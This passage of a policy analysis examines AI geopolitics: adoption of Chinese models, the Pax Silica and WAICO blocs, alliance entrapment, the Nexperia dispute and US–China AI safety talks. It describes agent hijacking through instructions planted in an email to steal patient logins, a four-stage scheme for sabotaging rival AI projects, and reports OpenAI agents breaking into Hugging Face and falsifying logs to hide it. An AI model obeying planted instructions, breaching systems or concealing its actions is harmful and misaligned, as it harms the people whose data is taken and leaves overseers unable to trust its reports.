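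OpenRouter's data is more useful for testing why people switch. North America accounted for nearly half of the tokens, and its developers could buy any American model. More than four-fifths of the tokens were in English. Neither restricted access nor language support can explain much of the growth among these users. They probably chose Chinese models because they were cheap, good enough and easy to adapt. Price is not a full explanation either. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation compared models on 13 benchmarks and found that one American model cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best for similar performance.

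Language matters more in Southeast Asia. Alibaba says its Qwen3 models handle 119 languages and dialects. In November 2025 AI Singapore, a national research programme, released a version of its Southeast Asian language model built on Qwen. Earlier versions used models from Meta and Google. Singapore was weeks away from co-founding Pax Silica and could use any American model, so restrictions don't explain the choice.

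Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* estimated DeepSeek's share of the chatbot market at 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia. The major American companies do not offer their chatbots in these countries. The estimated share was 18% in Ethiopia and 17% in Zimbabwe, and people across Africa used DeepSeek two to four times as much as people elsewhere. Microsoft attributed this to DeepSeek being free and to promotion through partners such as Huawei. Microsoft competes with DeepSeek and based its estimates on data from its own products, which may miss people who use only phones.

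The differences between these countries support part of the critics' claim. Where people cannot get American chatbots, many more of them use DeepSeek. Belarus, Cuba and Russia are also friendly with China, so DeepSeek's share there might have been fairly high anyway, but probably not as high as it is. However, the American limits in most middle-tier countries apply to chips, not models, and a government shortage of H100s is not why people in Zimbabwe chose DeepSeek.

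Selling more chips is therefore an indirect way for Washington to reduce other countries' use of Chinese models. More good American open-weight models would compete with Qwen and DeepSeek directly, but anyone could remove their safeguards. Cutting off hosted models, as in June, seems likely to help Chinese developers most. China could lose that advantage if it limits foreign access to some of its leading models, which Reuters reports Beijing is considering. Governments that had adopted Chinese AI to escape American decisions would keep the versions they had downloaded, but might not get the next ones.

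### Kazakhstan's two memberships

Kazakhstan has signed with both powers without moving closer to either. Its AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, signed the Pax Silica Declaration in Washington in late June 2026, and three weeks later Kazakhstan was one of 29 founders of WAICO. In Shanghai, President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev stood at Xi Jinping's right for the group photograph and opened his speech in Mandarin, according to RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*. He argued that no country should be merely a consumer of AI.

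Assel Bitabar, who wrote the analysis for the London think tank RUSI, explains that Kazakhstan needs technology from both superpowers and wants a say in the rules. American chip policy seems to have played little part. Kazakhstan needed licences even before November, yet its national supercomputer, which opened in 2025, runs on Nvidia chips. It also joined the American group before the Chinese one. Washington wants Kazakhstan's critical minerals for its supply chains, which gives the country more freedom than most to keep both memberships.

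The double membership alarmed American officials and helped prompt the draft letter. Kazakhstan did not visibly move towards China after the draft became public. In early October Tokayev praised the safety accord that leading American AI companies had just signed at the White House. Helsinki Times' *President Tokayev* (2026) reports that he proposed making this "Washington Model" the core of a UN treaty and offered Kazakhstan as a place for talks. Praising a voluntary accord was an easy way to please Washington, though, and Kazakhstan had not left WAICO when Bitabar wrote later that month. So far it has responded to the pressure with diplomacy and kept both memberships.

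This partly supports the defenders of coalitions, because a government that joins a Chinese organisation does not necessarily adopt Chinese rules. Kazakhstan, a founder of WAICO, has proposed an American text as the basis for a global treaty. The example is less reassuring about the letter, because Kazakhstan can promote that text to China's partners by belonging to both groups. If Kazakhstan had to choose, neither side would gain much from the states that side could no longer reach.

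### Different tests and different incidents

A divided market would matter for safety if each supplier brought its own tests and its own definition of an incident. The American export programme includes governance models, and WAICO's founders plan to align their national strategies. For example, a hospital in a non-aligned state might run an AI agent on a Chinese open-weight model in an American company's data centre. An attacker could hide instructions in an email that make the agent send out patients' login details. The Chinese developer can't see how people use a model they have downloaded, and the American company supplies only the computing power. If the hospital's government follows a framework that mostly defines incidents as harmful content, the theft might go unreported, and other hospitals would not hear about it.

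This kind of attack is called agent hijacking, and it is the part of the American test of DeepSeek that most directly concerns ordinary users. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model at the time were on average 12 times as likely as leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were working with. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. The center's better-known result, on how readily the model complied with malicious requests, concerns users who intend harm.

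A modest share of less secure agents could account for most successful attacks. Suppose attackers target 1,000 agents in a country, and attacks succeed against 1% of agents using American models and 12% of those using DeepSeek's. If all the agents used American models, 10 attacks would succeed. If 200 used DeepSeek's instead, attacks would succeed against 24 of those and 8 of the other 800. A fifth of the agents would then account for three-quarters of the 32 successful attacks.

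There are good reasons to be cautious about the test results. The Commerce Department, which runs the center, also promotes American AI exports, and its secretary used the results to warn against relying on foreign AI. The tested models date from 2025, and developers in both countries have released many since. A government can also test an open-weight model itself before using it, but needs an American company's cooperation to examine a closed model as deeply. Malaysia or Kazakhstan could repeat the American test on the latest DeepSeek model and publish the results.

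A country also does not have to adopt its supplier's rules. Singapore uses China's Qwen for its language model, buys American chips and compares its own testing framework with both powers' frameworks. A government that did the same could require everyone who operates an AI agent in its territory to report when the agent is hijacked, whoever built the model. It would then have comparable records of incidents involving Chinese and American systems, which neither Washington nor Beijing can easily collect alone.

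## Whether a coalition can draw its members into a conflict

A government that chooses a side in AI also takes on some of its partners' disputes. Entrapment happens when an ally draws a state into a conflict it would not have chosen. This could happen in Pax Silica even though it is not a military alliance and its members have not promised to defend one another, because a dispute can do a lot of damage without military force. Such a dispute would also hurt safety cooperation, since governments in a serious quarrel often stop talking to each other.

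### Fear of abandonment and fear of entrapment

Snyder (1984), in *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics*, argued that members of an alliance fear both abandonment, when an ally fails to help in a crisis, and entrapment, when an ally draws them into its conflict. Easing one fear increases the other. If a state promises firm support, its ally has less reason to leave but more freedom to take risks. If the state keeps its distance, the ally behaves more carefully but may look for another partner.

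The choice also affects the rival. Firm support for an ally may deter the rival or provoke it, and a friendly gesture to the rival may calm it or alarm the ally. Snyder's example was Britain in the decade before the First World War. The foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, realised that Britain's closer ties with France and Russia were making Germany feel encircled, but he could do little about it because he feared that France and Russia would desert Britain if he tried. Similarly, a member of an AI bloc might turn down safety work with China to avoid upsetting Washington.

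Snyder thought the problem was milder when two superpowers dominated, because their allies had no real alternative and the superpowers could make deals with each other at little risk. If that holds for AI, Pax Silica should not stop Washington from reaching a safety agreement with Beijing, but the coalition's smaller members would have more reason to fear a deal made without them.

*Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks* (Christensen and Snyder, 1990) explains why some allies follow one another into war almost automatically. When several powers are about equally strong, each needs its allies to survive. If their leaders also believe that attack has the advantage, they cannot wait while a rival defeats an ally, so one reckless member pulls in the rest. If they believe that defence has the advantage, they leave the fighting to others, as Britain and France tried to do in the 1930s.

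The usual example of a chain gang is 1914. Murphy, writing for the Heritage Foundation, an American think tank, describes how German support encouraged Austria-Hungary to make humiliating demands of Serbia, which brought in Russia and then the rest of Europe. However, Onea (2024) notes in *How to entrap your protector* that recent research casts doubt on whether Austria-Hungary entrapped Germany.

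Some of the same conditions exist in an AI coalition. Officials who think a lead of a few months could be decisive believe, in effect, that attack has the advantage. The supply chain also makes members depend on one another more equally than NATO's members did. The United States could have defended itself without the Netherlands in 1970, but today no American company can make the most advanced chips without Dutch machines.

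### Beckley's test of the American record

The theory explains how entrapment could happen but not how often it does. *The Myth of Entangling Alliances* (Beckley, 2015) looks for it in every American military conflict since 1948, which it gives as the year of the country's first peacetime alliance. According to *Article Review 52* (Lind, 2016), a critique of the study, Beckley used a dataset of 188 disputes up to 2010 and asked whether an alliance had caused American leaders to depart from the national interest. He found some evidence of this in 18 disputes, or about 10%.

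Those 18 disputes belonged to five conflicts: the Taiwan Strait crises of 1954 and 1995–96, the Vietnam War, and the interventions in Bosnia and Kosovo. Beckley found other important motives in these cases. He also found at least four cases in which allies kept the United States from escalating, and seven in which the United States broke a commitment or held an ally back. He concluded that American leaders had mostly entrapped themselves by exaggerating threats and underestimating the costs of war. RAND's *Do Alliances and Partnerships Entangle the United States in Conflict?* adds that scholars have found no war in which the United States fought for an ally that an American promise had emboldened.

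Lind's main criticism is that Beckley defines entanglement too narrowly. American officials argued that they had to fight in Vietnam to keep the trust of Japan and NATO, although the NATO allies did not want them to. Beckley treats this as the Americans' own mistake. Lind replies that a country that goes to war to protect its reputation with allies is entangled, whether or not its reasoning is sound.

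She also objects that he examined only the 18 suspicious disputes closely. The other 170 include the Korean War, the Berlin crises and the Cuban missile crisis. In all of these, American officials worried about how allies would judge them. Counting disputes also ignores their size. Vietnam accounts for about 58,000 of the roughly 100,000 American deaths in the wars of that period. If Korea also counted as entanglement, the two wars would account for more than nine-tenths of those deaths.

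The larger problem for Pax Silica is that Beckley studied the strongest member of every alliance in his data. Most members of Pax Silica instead have a much stronger partner that might draw them in. Onea uses the term reverse entrapment for cases where a weaker ally joins a conflict to win favour or avoid punishment. Australia sent about 60,000 troops to Vietnam over the course of the war, partly to secure American protection. Britain belonged to the same regional defence treaty but sent no combat troops, and it remained a close American ally. Weaker members can therefore refuse, but some will not want to take that risk.

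### How a guarantee changes a member's choices

Suppose a coalition member is considering taking control of a Chinese-owned chip company, which would be worth 3 units to it. China might retaliate by cutting off exports, and the member would then lose 10 units. If the member is on its own and the chance of retaliation is 50%, its expected loss from retaliation is 5 units, more than the 3 it would gain, so it leaves the company alone.

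Now its allies promise to cover half of any loss. This makes China a little more cautious, so the chance of retaliation falls to 40%. The member expects to lose only 2 units (40% of 5), so it goes ahead.

| Allies' promise | Chance of retaliation if the member acts | Member's expected loss | Allies' expected loss | Does the member act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 5 | 0 | No |
| Half of any loss | 40% | 2 | 2 | Yes |
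| Half of the loss, but only if the member did not start the dispute | 50% | 5 | 0 | No |

With the open-ended promise, the coalition as a whole gains 3 units, expects to lose 4, and faces a 40% chance of a trade fight that would not happen without it. Benson, in *Constructing International Security* (2012), calls this moral hazard, meaning that protection from the consequences of a risk tempts people to take it. A promise that covers only unprovoked retaliation removes the temptation.

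Emboldening an ally can also prevent conflict, as Benson, Meirowitz and Ramsay argue. Suppose China demands a concession worth 6 units and threatens the same 10-unit export cut. Alone, the member gives in, because it would lose more by refusing. If its allies cover half the loss from the export cut, it would lose only 5 units by refusing, so it refuses. If China expects this, it has less reason to make the demand. The conditional promise also applies here, since the member did nothing to provoke the threat.

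It can be difficult to decide who started a dispute. Benson's advice depends partly on how well the guaranteeing ally can observe the events that lead to a fight. If it cannot observe them well, Benson finds that it may do better to leave the member and its opponent unsure whether it will help, so that the member keeps some of the risk.

### The Nexperia dispute

The case of the Dutch chipmaker Nexperia shows how quickly economic retaliation can spread and how hard it is to say who started it. Nexperia makes cheap, simple chips that carmakers use in large numbers. The Chinese company Wingtech bought it in 2019. The United States put Wingtech on a trade blacklist in December 2024. On 29 September 2025, it extended the restrictions to any company at least half-owned by a blacklisted one, including Nexperia.

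The next day the Dutch government used a 1952 law to give its economics minister the power to block or reverse Nexperia's decisions. It said it feared the company would move important technology and production to China. Within days an Amsterdam court suspended the chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, who had founded Wingtech, and put Wingtech's voting rights under an independent administrator. Many reports called this a seizure, although Wingtech remained the owner.

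On 4 October China's commerce ministry stopped Nexperia's Chinese operations from exporting. About 70% of the company's shipments came from a plant in Dongguan that assembled and tested chips, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026). Nexperia made many of its wafers, the silicon discs that hold the unfinished chips, in Europe and sent them to Dongguan. The European headquarters then halted wafer shipments to the Chinese subsidiary, citing unpaid bills, according to Evertiq's *Wingtech sues Nexperia leadership* (2026).

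Carmakers soon ran short. By the end of October, Honda had stopped production at a plant in Mexico and cut output in the United States and Canada, and the German parts maker Bosch was preparing shorter hours for some workers. The Japanese and Mexican governments had no part in the dispute.

The United States and China eased the dispute after Trump met Xi in South Korea on 30 October. The United States suspended its ownership rule for a year, and China began to allow exports again. The Dutch government suspended its order in November after talks with China, but the court's measures stayed in force (Avcioglu, 2026, *Chinese chip firm Wingtech files lawsuit against Nexperia Netherlands over control dispute*). By May 2026 Nexperia had in effect split into a Chinese half and a Dutch-run half. That month Wingtech sued Nexperia in China for 8 billion yuan, about €1 billion. In November Nexperia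 claimed $2 billion from Wingtech and three other defendants (Li, 2026, *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*).

Whether this was entrapment depends on why the Dutch acted. Court papers showed that American officials had told them in June 2025 that Zhang would probably have to leave for Nexperia to escape the blacklist. The minister denied acting under American pressure, and his government had its own reasons for keeping the factories. Snyder's definition of entrapment includes conflicts over interests that a state shares only in part, and the case fits that fairly well. The Netherlands also experienced something like abandonment, because the Americans settled their side of the quarrel with Beijing while the Dutch still had a divided company.

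Pax Silica did not exist then. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) lists the Netherlands as a member by June 2026, but membership would help it little in a similar dispute. The San Francisco Declaration does not promise stockpiles or compensation, and the Netherlands has not signed it.

The two halves of Nexperia have since become less dependent on each other. Yicai Global reports that the Chinese half had rebuilt its supply chain by September 2026, while the Dutch-run half is expanding plants outside China. Another dispute of this kind would therefore do less damage, which also gives each side less reason to avoid starting one.

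### Sabotage of a rival's AI project

An attack on an AI project would be harder to settle than a trade dispute. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google head Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argues that such attacks should be expected if one state tries to dominate AI alone. Its rivals would fear that the state might gain overwhelming power over them if its project succeeded, and that everyone would be in danger if its developers lost control.

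The three call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear idea of mutual assured destruction. It works in stages:

1. States spy on each other's leading AI projects.
2. If a project looks like a bid for dominance, a rival secretly interferes with it, for instance by corrupting a training run.
3. If that fails, the rival openly attacks the power supply or cooling of the data centre by computer.
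4. As a last resort, it bombs the data centre.

Because each government knows its rivals could do this, none should think the bid is worth making. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang believe the great powers are already roughly in this position. To keep it stable, they want governments to make the stages of escalation clear, build data centres away from cities, and let rivals see enough to avoid mistaken attacks.

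Their scheme mostly treats each side as a single decision-maker, but a coalition has several. If American intelligence found an alarming project in China, consulting some 25 signatories could give away the secret. Washington would probably decide alone, and China could retaliate against any member. NATO had a similar problem with nuclear weapons. In 1962 the United States and Britain promised to consult their allies before using them, but only if time and circumstances allowed.

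The other problem is that the targets could be in a host country. In May 2025 G42 and several American companies announced plans for a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi that would eventually draw five gigawatts of power. If an American company trained a model there that China considered a bid for dominance, the Emirates could be attacked over a project it did not control. China might hesitate to attack a country it has good relations with, so hosting abroad could also protect the project. But a demand that the host choose a side would weaken those relations and therefore the protection.

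The threat also depends on states being able to tell a bid for dominance from ordinary research, and sabotage from an accident. Beijing might mistake an escaped American AI agent for the second stage of MAIM and retaliate. A government that hosts an American data centre would therefore need the same incident warnings as Washington and Beijing, but the channel those two discussed in September was only for them.

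### Taiwan

By most estimates, Taiwan makes about nine-tenths of the world's most advanced chips. If a war or blockade stopped its chip factories, Nvidia would have few of its best chips to sell, ASML would lose one of its largest customers, and South Korean companies would have far fewer buyers for the memory that goes with those chips. So even a coalition member with no opinion on whether Taiwan belongs to China has a large interest in what happens to the factories.

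Onea argues that a weaker state can deliberately draw a stronger one into a conflict if the weaker state's loyalty gives the stronger one an advantage over other powers, and if their arrangement is informal and sets no clear limit on the commitment. His example is the Ottoman Empire, which drew Britain into the Crimean War against Russia. Both conditions hold for Taiwan. Its chips give the United States an advantage over China, and Washington sells it weapons without promising to defend it.

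The United States has dealt with this risk before. In 1954 Taiwan's leader, Chiang Kai-shek, held small islands close to the mainland that were hard to defend and gave him a chance to provoke the Communists. The defence treaty that Washington signed with him that December named only Taiwan and the nearby Pescadores islands, and could be extended only by later agreement. Chiang's government also accepted, in an exchange of notes, that it would use force only by joint agreement, except in emergency self-defence.

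That treaty ended in 1980, and American policy has been ambiguous since. *Strategic Ambiguity or Commitment*, a paper that models the choice, concludes that ambiguity deters best. China behaves as if the United States would defend Taiwan, while Taiwan prepares as if it would not. Ambiguity works only if both governments prepare for the outcome they like least, so the paper's result may not hold if a leader guesses differently.

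Taiwan seems unlikely to provoke China deliberately for now, since most of its voters prefer the status quo. Smaller steps can still bring Chinese retaliation against other countries. In November 2025, after Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi said that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could threaten Japan's survival, China advised its citizens not to travel to Japan and halted imports of Japanese seafood. Lind observes that America's Asian allies do not want a war over Taiwan, yet many Americans argue that the United States must defend the island to keep its allies' trust.

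Pax Silica could increase or reduce the danger. If its members build more chip factories outside Taiwan, each will have less reason to join a war over the island, but China will have less reason to expect them to. American limits on chip sales to China also weaken deterrence, because if Chinese companies cannot buy the best Taiwanese chips, China would lose less if a war destroyed the factories.

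### Restraint and safeguards

Allies can also stop one another from fighting. In 1956 the United States withheld financial support and forced Britain and France to abandon their invasion of Egypt. Beckley thinks allies give American leaders a second opinion and political cover for staying out of a war. In AI, the United States needs Dutch and Japanese help to restrict sales of chipmaking machines, so both governments have a chance to object before a new restriction brings retaliation.

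States have usually limited their promises as well. In *Constructing International Security*, Benson counts 259 alliances formed between 1816 and 2000 to deter attacks on allies. Of these, 74 promised help in all circumstances, 139 promised it only if an outsider started the conflict, and 46 left the response open. RAND reports that states in conditional alliances have generally been less likely to start conflicts.

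The table compares the main safeguards with Pax Silica's declarations.

| Safeguard | Precedent | Pax Silica texts |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow commitment | NATO's guarantee covers a defined area, which excluded the Falkland Islands in 1982 | No promise of defence, but no stated limit to members' common cause |
| Choice of response | Each NATO member takes the action it thinks necessary | Nothing binds members, so they can choose |
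| Consultation | Any NATO member can ask for talks when it feels threatened | None |
| Host's consent | A 1952 agreement made emergency use of American bases in Britain a joint decision | None |
| Exit | A year's notice in NATO | No procedure, though members could stop taking part |

The host's consent has mattered in practice. In 1986 American bombers flew from Britain to attack Libya with the British government's permission, while France refused to let them cross its territory. A government that hosts a foreign company's data centre could, for example, ask for advance notice of any training run above an agreed size and the right to refuse it.

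Pax Silica's members have no legal duty to join a partner's dispute, which protects them, but Onea's work on informal arrangements suggests that this protection is incomplete. The signatories of the San Francisco Declaration affirm that "the security of each participant is strengthened by the vigilance of all", according to the text reprinted in Tulsa Today. A member pressed to support an American measure could not point to a clause limiting what it had agreed to. The State Department's draft letter describes signing as a commitment, which shows how officials might use that vagueness.

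The proposed working groups could supply the missing rules without a treaty. The most useful rule would require a member to warn the others before it takes a step likely to provoke retaliation against them, such as taking control of a company or blacklisting its owner. It would have required the US government to discuss its ownership rule with the Dutch and Japanese governments before September 2025, and carmakers might have had time to stockpile chips.

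## How US–China safety talks fared while the blocs grew, 2024 to 2026

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in May 2024, before either country had founded an international AI grouping. They agreed to set up an emergency channel in September 2026, after both had done so. If blocs prevent safety cooperation, the effect should be visible in what the two governments said and did between those dates.

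### Geneva, Lima and the gap

President Biden and Xi Jinping discussed the dangers of AI when they met near San Francisco in November 2023. Xi and his foreign minister seemed serious about wanting an emergency channel, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). The two governments sent delegations to Geneva in May 2024. Tarun Chhabra, who now works for Anthropic, helped lead the American side.

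Four people who attended told the newspaper that the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and soon turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal for limits as a trap. Sullivan had championed the chip controls, so he had a reason to blame the failure on Chinese suspicion. Still, Geneva is the critics' best example of technology restrictions getting in the way of a safety talk.

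In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published the pledge. It covers the decision to launch, but not the AI systems that might warn of an attack or suggest targets. Neither side can check that the other is keeping it. Neither leader wanted to leave the decision to a machine, so the pledge was easy to make.

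Sullivan says he urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue, but it did not seem interested. The talks lapsed for about 18 months. Pax Silica began 13 months into that gap, so it cannot have caused the break. The simplest explanation is the change of government in Washington, though this account comes from a member of the previous administration.

### The agreement of September 2026

Before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, officials quietly explored reviving the channel. They told the Los Angeles Times that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos Preview had alarmed both governments. Relations were otherwise poor. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) lists new American sanctions on Chinese companies and a White House memo accusing Chinese groups of stealing American AI on an "industrial scale". The two leaders agreed on boards for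 trade and investment but did not yet revive the channel.

The US–China AI dialogue came out of trade negotiations. American and Chinese teams met in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who lead the trade talks, set up the dialogue and held its first session there, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. Days later, at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington, each government published a list of results.

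The lists mostly agree. Both include a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, another session by or in November, and a bilateral channel for incidents. They differ over the name of the technology. According to the White House fact sheet, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), the two leaders agreed to call it "super intelligence". The Chinese list, in the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), uses "AI". Asked about this, the ministry said it valued and respected the American term, according to World Journal's *中美11月將針對AI對話 央視旗下媒體提出3方向*. The difference would matter if the two terms were read differently. "Superintelligence" usually refers to systems far more capable than people, so a government could avoid reporting an accident by arguing that an ordinary AI agent did not qualify.

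According to the Chinese list, the two militaries will also conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. The memorandum could help in a crisis that begins with an AI system, but it is separate from the AI channel.

### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

On 10 November, Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. His remark was the first sign that the dialogue might go beyond incident warning. HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026) reports that he also said neither country should have illusions about their differences.

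Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, four days after the San Francisco Declaration and three days after the Commerce Department's new chip rule. A short Chinese account in Global Times (2026), citing the state news agency Xinhua, reports that Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control.

The American account goes further. Bessent told CNBC the next day that the two presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Trump told reporters, without giving details, that he and Xi would draw up "joint guardrails, the two of us", according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026). In Shenzhen he had said that the United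 States opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI, so it is unclear what the guardrails would be.

No written statement after the talks included the military pledge, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Both governments had published the nuclear pledge in 2024, but this wider one is known only from Bessent's account. In the same interview, he described it once as covering "any" military decision and once as covering only "major" actions. Warships carry guns that fire automatically at incoming missiles because a crew would react too slowly. Putting AI in control of such a gun would break the first version of the pledge but perhaps not the second. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report, raises the question of whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the whole operation.

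The table places each step on the ladder of safety cooperation.

| Step | In both governments' accounts | In American accounts only | Place on the ladder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Talks on AI risk | China dwelt on export controls | Below incident warning |
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans decide on nuclear use | Nothing further | A principle that neither side can check |
| Beijing, May 2026 | No AI channel | Interest in creating one | Below incident warning |
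| Washington, September 2026 | Dialogue and incident channel | A shared term, "super intelligence" | Incident warning, agreed but not yet operating |
| Bessent's speech, 10 November 2026 | Not a joint statement | Expected exchange on testing | Shared test methods, as an intention |
| Shenzhen, 19 November 2026 | AI should stay under human control | Joint guardrails, humans in military decisions | Common standards, in words only |

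The two sides' statements have advanced faster than their work. Only the dialogue had begun by the Shenzhen meeting, although the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that week, in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, that the two sides had confirmed 27 November for the next session. The two presidents were also due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, where they would have to settle the tariff cuts and possibly the future of the trade truce.

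### What the channel still lacks

Suppose an American company's AI agent escapes a test and breaks into a Chinese hospital's network. For the US to warn China, the company has to notice the break-in and tell its government. An official then has to decide that it is serious enough to report and call a Chinese office that knows what to do with the information. Neither government has published a threshold for reporting or named the offices that would make and receive the call.

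Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that both governments would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents. The July attack on Hugging Face supports his point. OpenAI's technical report dates the attack to 11–13 July, but the company did not find out until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. If the target had been Chinese, Washington would have had nothing reliable to tell Beijing for a week.

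Analysts disagree about the threshold for a warning. Triolo suggests one whenever an autonomous agent gains unauthorised access to systems in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The Hugging Face break-in would clearly meet Triolo's test, but perhaps not Chan's. A low threshold gives both governments more practice with warnings, but it also leads to more embarrassing disclosures, which give each government a reason to stop reporting.

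Chan's colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes accidents in AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. She wants both leaders to hear quickly about any incident that affects nuclear command systems. The channel suits accidents much better, because a government that has ordered an attack will not announce it. A government could still use the channel to warn about an attack by criminals using one of its companies' models.

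The most detailed Chinese proposal comes from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, which spoke to people involved in the negotiations. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* recommends that the two sides:

- define major risks and serious loss of control
- settle which incidents to report, how quickly, and with what information
- decide what happens if one side fails to report

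The last point goes further than the American suggestions because it would turn a courtesy into an obligation, although neither side could enforce it without some way to learn of incidents the other had hidden. Yuyuan Tantian also proposes a running record of past cases so that experts can see how the dangers are changing.

The account quotes Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, as saying that his state could act sooner than the federal government and build trust that way. California already requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to a state agency within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. American officials could start from California's definition of a critical safety incident, but 15 days is far too slow for an emergency line.

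Other analysts propose steps beyond the channel. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, argue that the two governments need to get into the habit of talking before an emergency. In the Chinese magazine Caixin, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2026) suggests that the dialogue should next cover what developers must do before they release a system, which would move the talks towards common standards. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University would start with a more basic conversation about how each country sees the risks.

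None of these proposals includes inspection. A warning channel can work without it, because the victim often has its own evidence that something happened. The guardrails and the military pledge have no such safeguard. Outsiders can't tell from a drone strike whether an officer or an algorithm chose the target, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

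### Why the talks restarted in 2026

**American strength**, the explanation defenders of blocs would expect, should have produced Chinese concessions, but the published texts contain few. Trump said the United States had begun the Asian trip from a position of "unmatched economic and diplomatic strength", yet China, which had shown interest in a channel in 2023, has accepted no inspection since then. The only specific limit China has agreed to in a published text is the 2024 nuclear pledge, which Biden also made. Washington changed its position more, since the Trump administration had let the dialogue lapse. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former White House official, says the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. He thinks the September results may be close to the most that relations now allow.

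**Alarm** fits the timing better. The Trump administration became interested within weeks of Mythos Preview's release, and the agreement followed a summer in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face and falsified logs to hide it. The agenda fits too. After the September summit, Bessent said that future talks could cover uncontrollable agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. But alarm is hard to separate from strength, because Mythos Preview also showed Beijing how far ahead an American company was.

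Trade bargaining explains why the agreement came in September and who signed it. The negotiators were already preparing for a summit, and a channel for talks was easy to announce alongside $30 billion of tariff cuts by each side. Trade bargaining does not explain why they chose AI, which is harder to make progress on than farm exports. The link to trade may also make the dialogue fragile. The trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*), and if it collapsed, the officials responsible for AI would be the ones fighting over tariffs.

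**The leaders' relationship** is the explanation Chinese officials prefer. Foreign Minister Wang Yi called meetings between the two presidents the "anchor" of relations, according to *Visit Chalks Out Path to More Stability*, a Los Angeles Times supplement that Chinese state media paid for. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that there would never be a problem while they were in charge. Their good relations probably made it easier for Trump to drop his objections to guardrails. But good relations were not enough to produce an AI channel in October 2025, when their meeting in South Korea only eased a trade dispute.

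Alarm about AI therefore best explains why the two governments discussed it at all, and trade best explains when. Strength may have mattered to Beijing in ways it would not admit, but the talks can be explained without it.

### What the overlap can prove

Pax Silica and WAICO were growing while the talks recovered. Between the May and September summits, Pax Silica admitted its largest group of new members, China founded WAICO with 28 other countries, and American officials drafted the letter telling partners to choose a side. The Shenzhen meeting then went ahead despite the San Francisco Declaration and the chip rule. This is good evidence that blocs do not make safety talks between rivals impossible.

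The September agreement is much weaker evidence about whether blocs make cooperation harder. Suppose someone began 2026 thinking it equally likely that blocs prevent such agreements or have no effect on them, and expected a 20% chance of a September agreement in the first case and 50% in the second. After the agreement, they should put the chance that blocs prevent cooperation at about 29%. If the claim is only that blocs limit cooperation to basic steps, a simple channel would be almost as likely as if blocs had no effect, say 45%, and the agreement would lower their belief only from 50% to 47%.

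Nobody can know how the talks would have gone without the blocs. The two governments might already be comparing test results, or they might have had no reason to hurry. Alarm about AI may also have caused both the coalition-building and the talks, in which case neither had much effect on the other.

The record suggests that American export controls cause more trouble than American coalitions such as Pax Silica. In Geneva the Chinese complained about export controls, and China's foreign and commerce ministries both opposed the November chip rule. Beijing also objects to Pax Silica, but has not turned a safety meeting into an argument about it. Membership of a coalition might therefore matter less than the restrictions its members help to enforce. Those restrictions are a tolerable irritation as long as the talks concern only warnings, but they would be a bigger obstacle to comparing test results,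 which reveal more.

### The states outside the talks

The channel is for two governments, but AI incidents can affect other countries. VOA reports that Australia said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Australia is a founding member of Pax Silica, but neither the American nor the Chinese list provides for notifying it of such an incident. Countries that host Chinese or American data centres are in the same position, whichever grouping they belong to.

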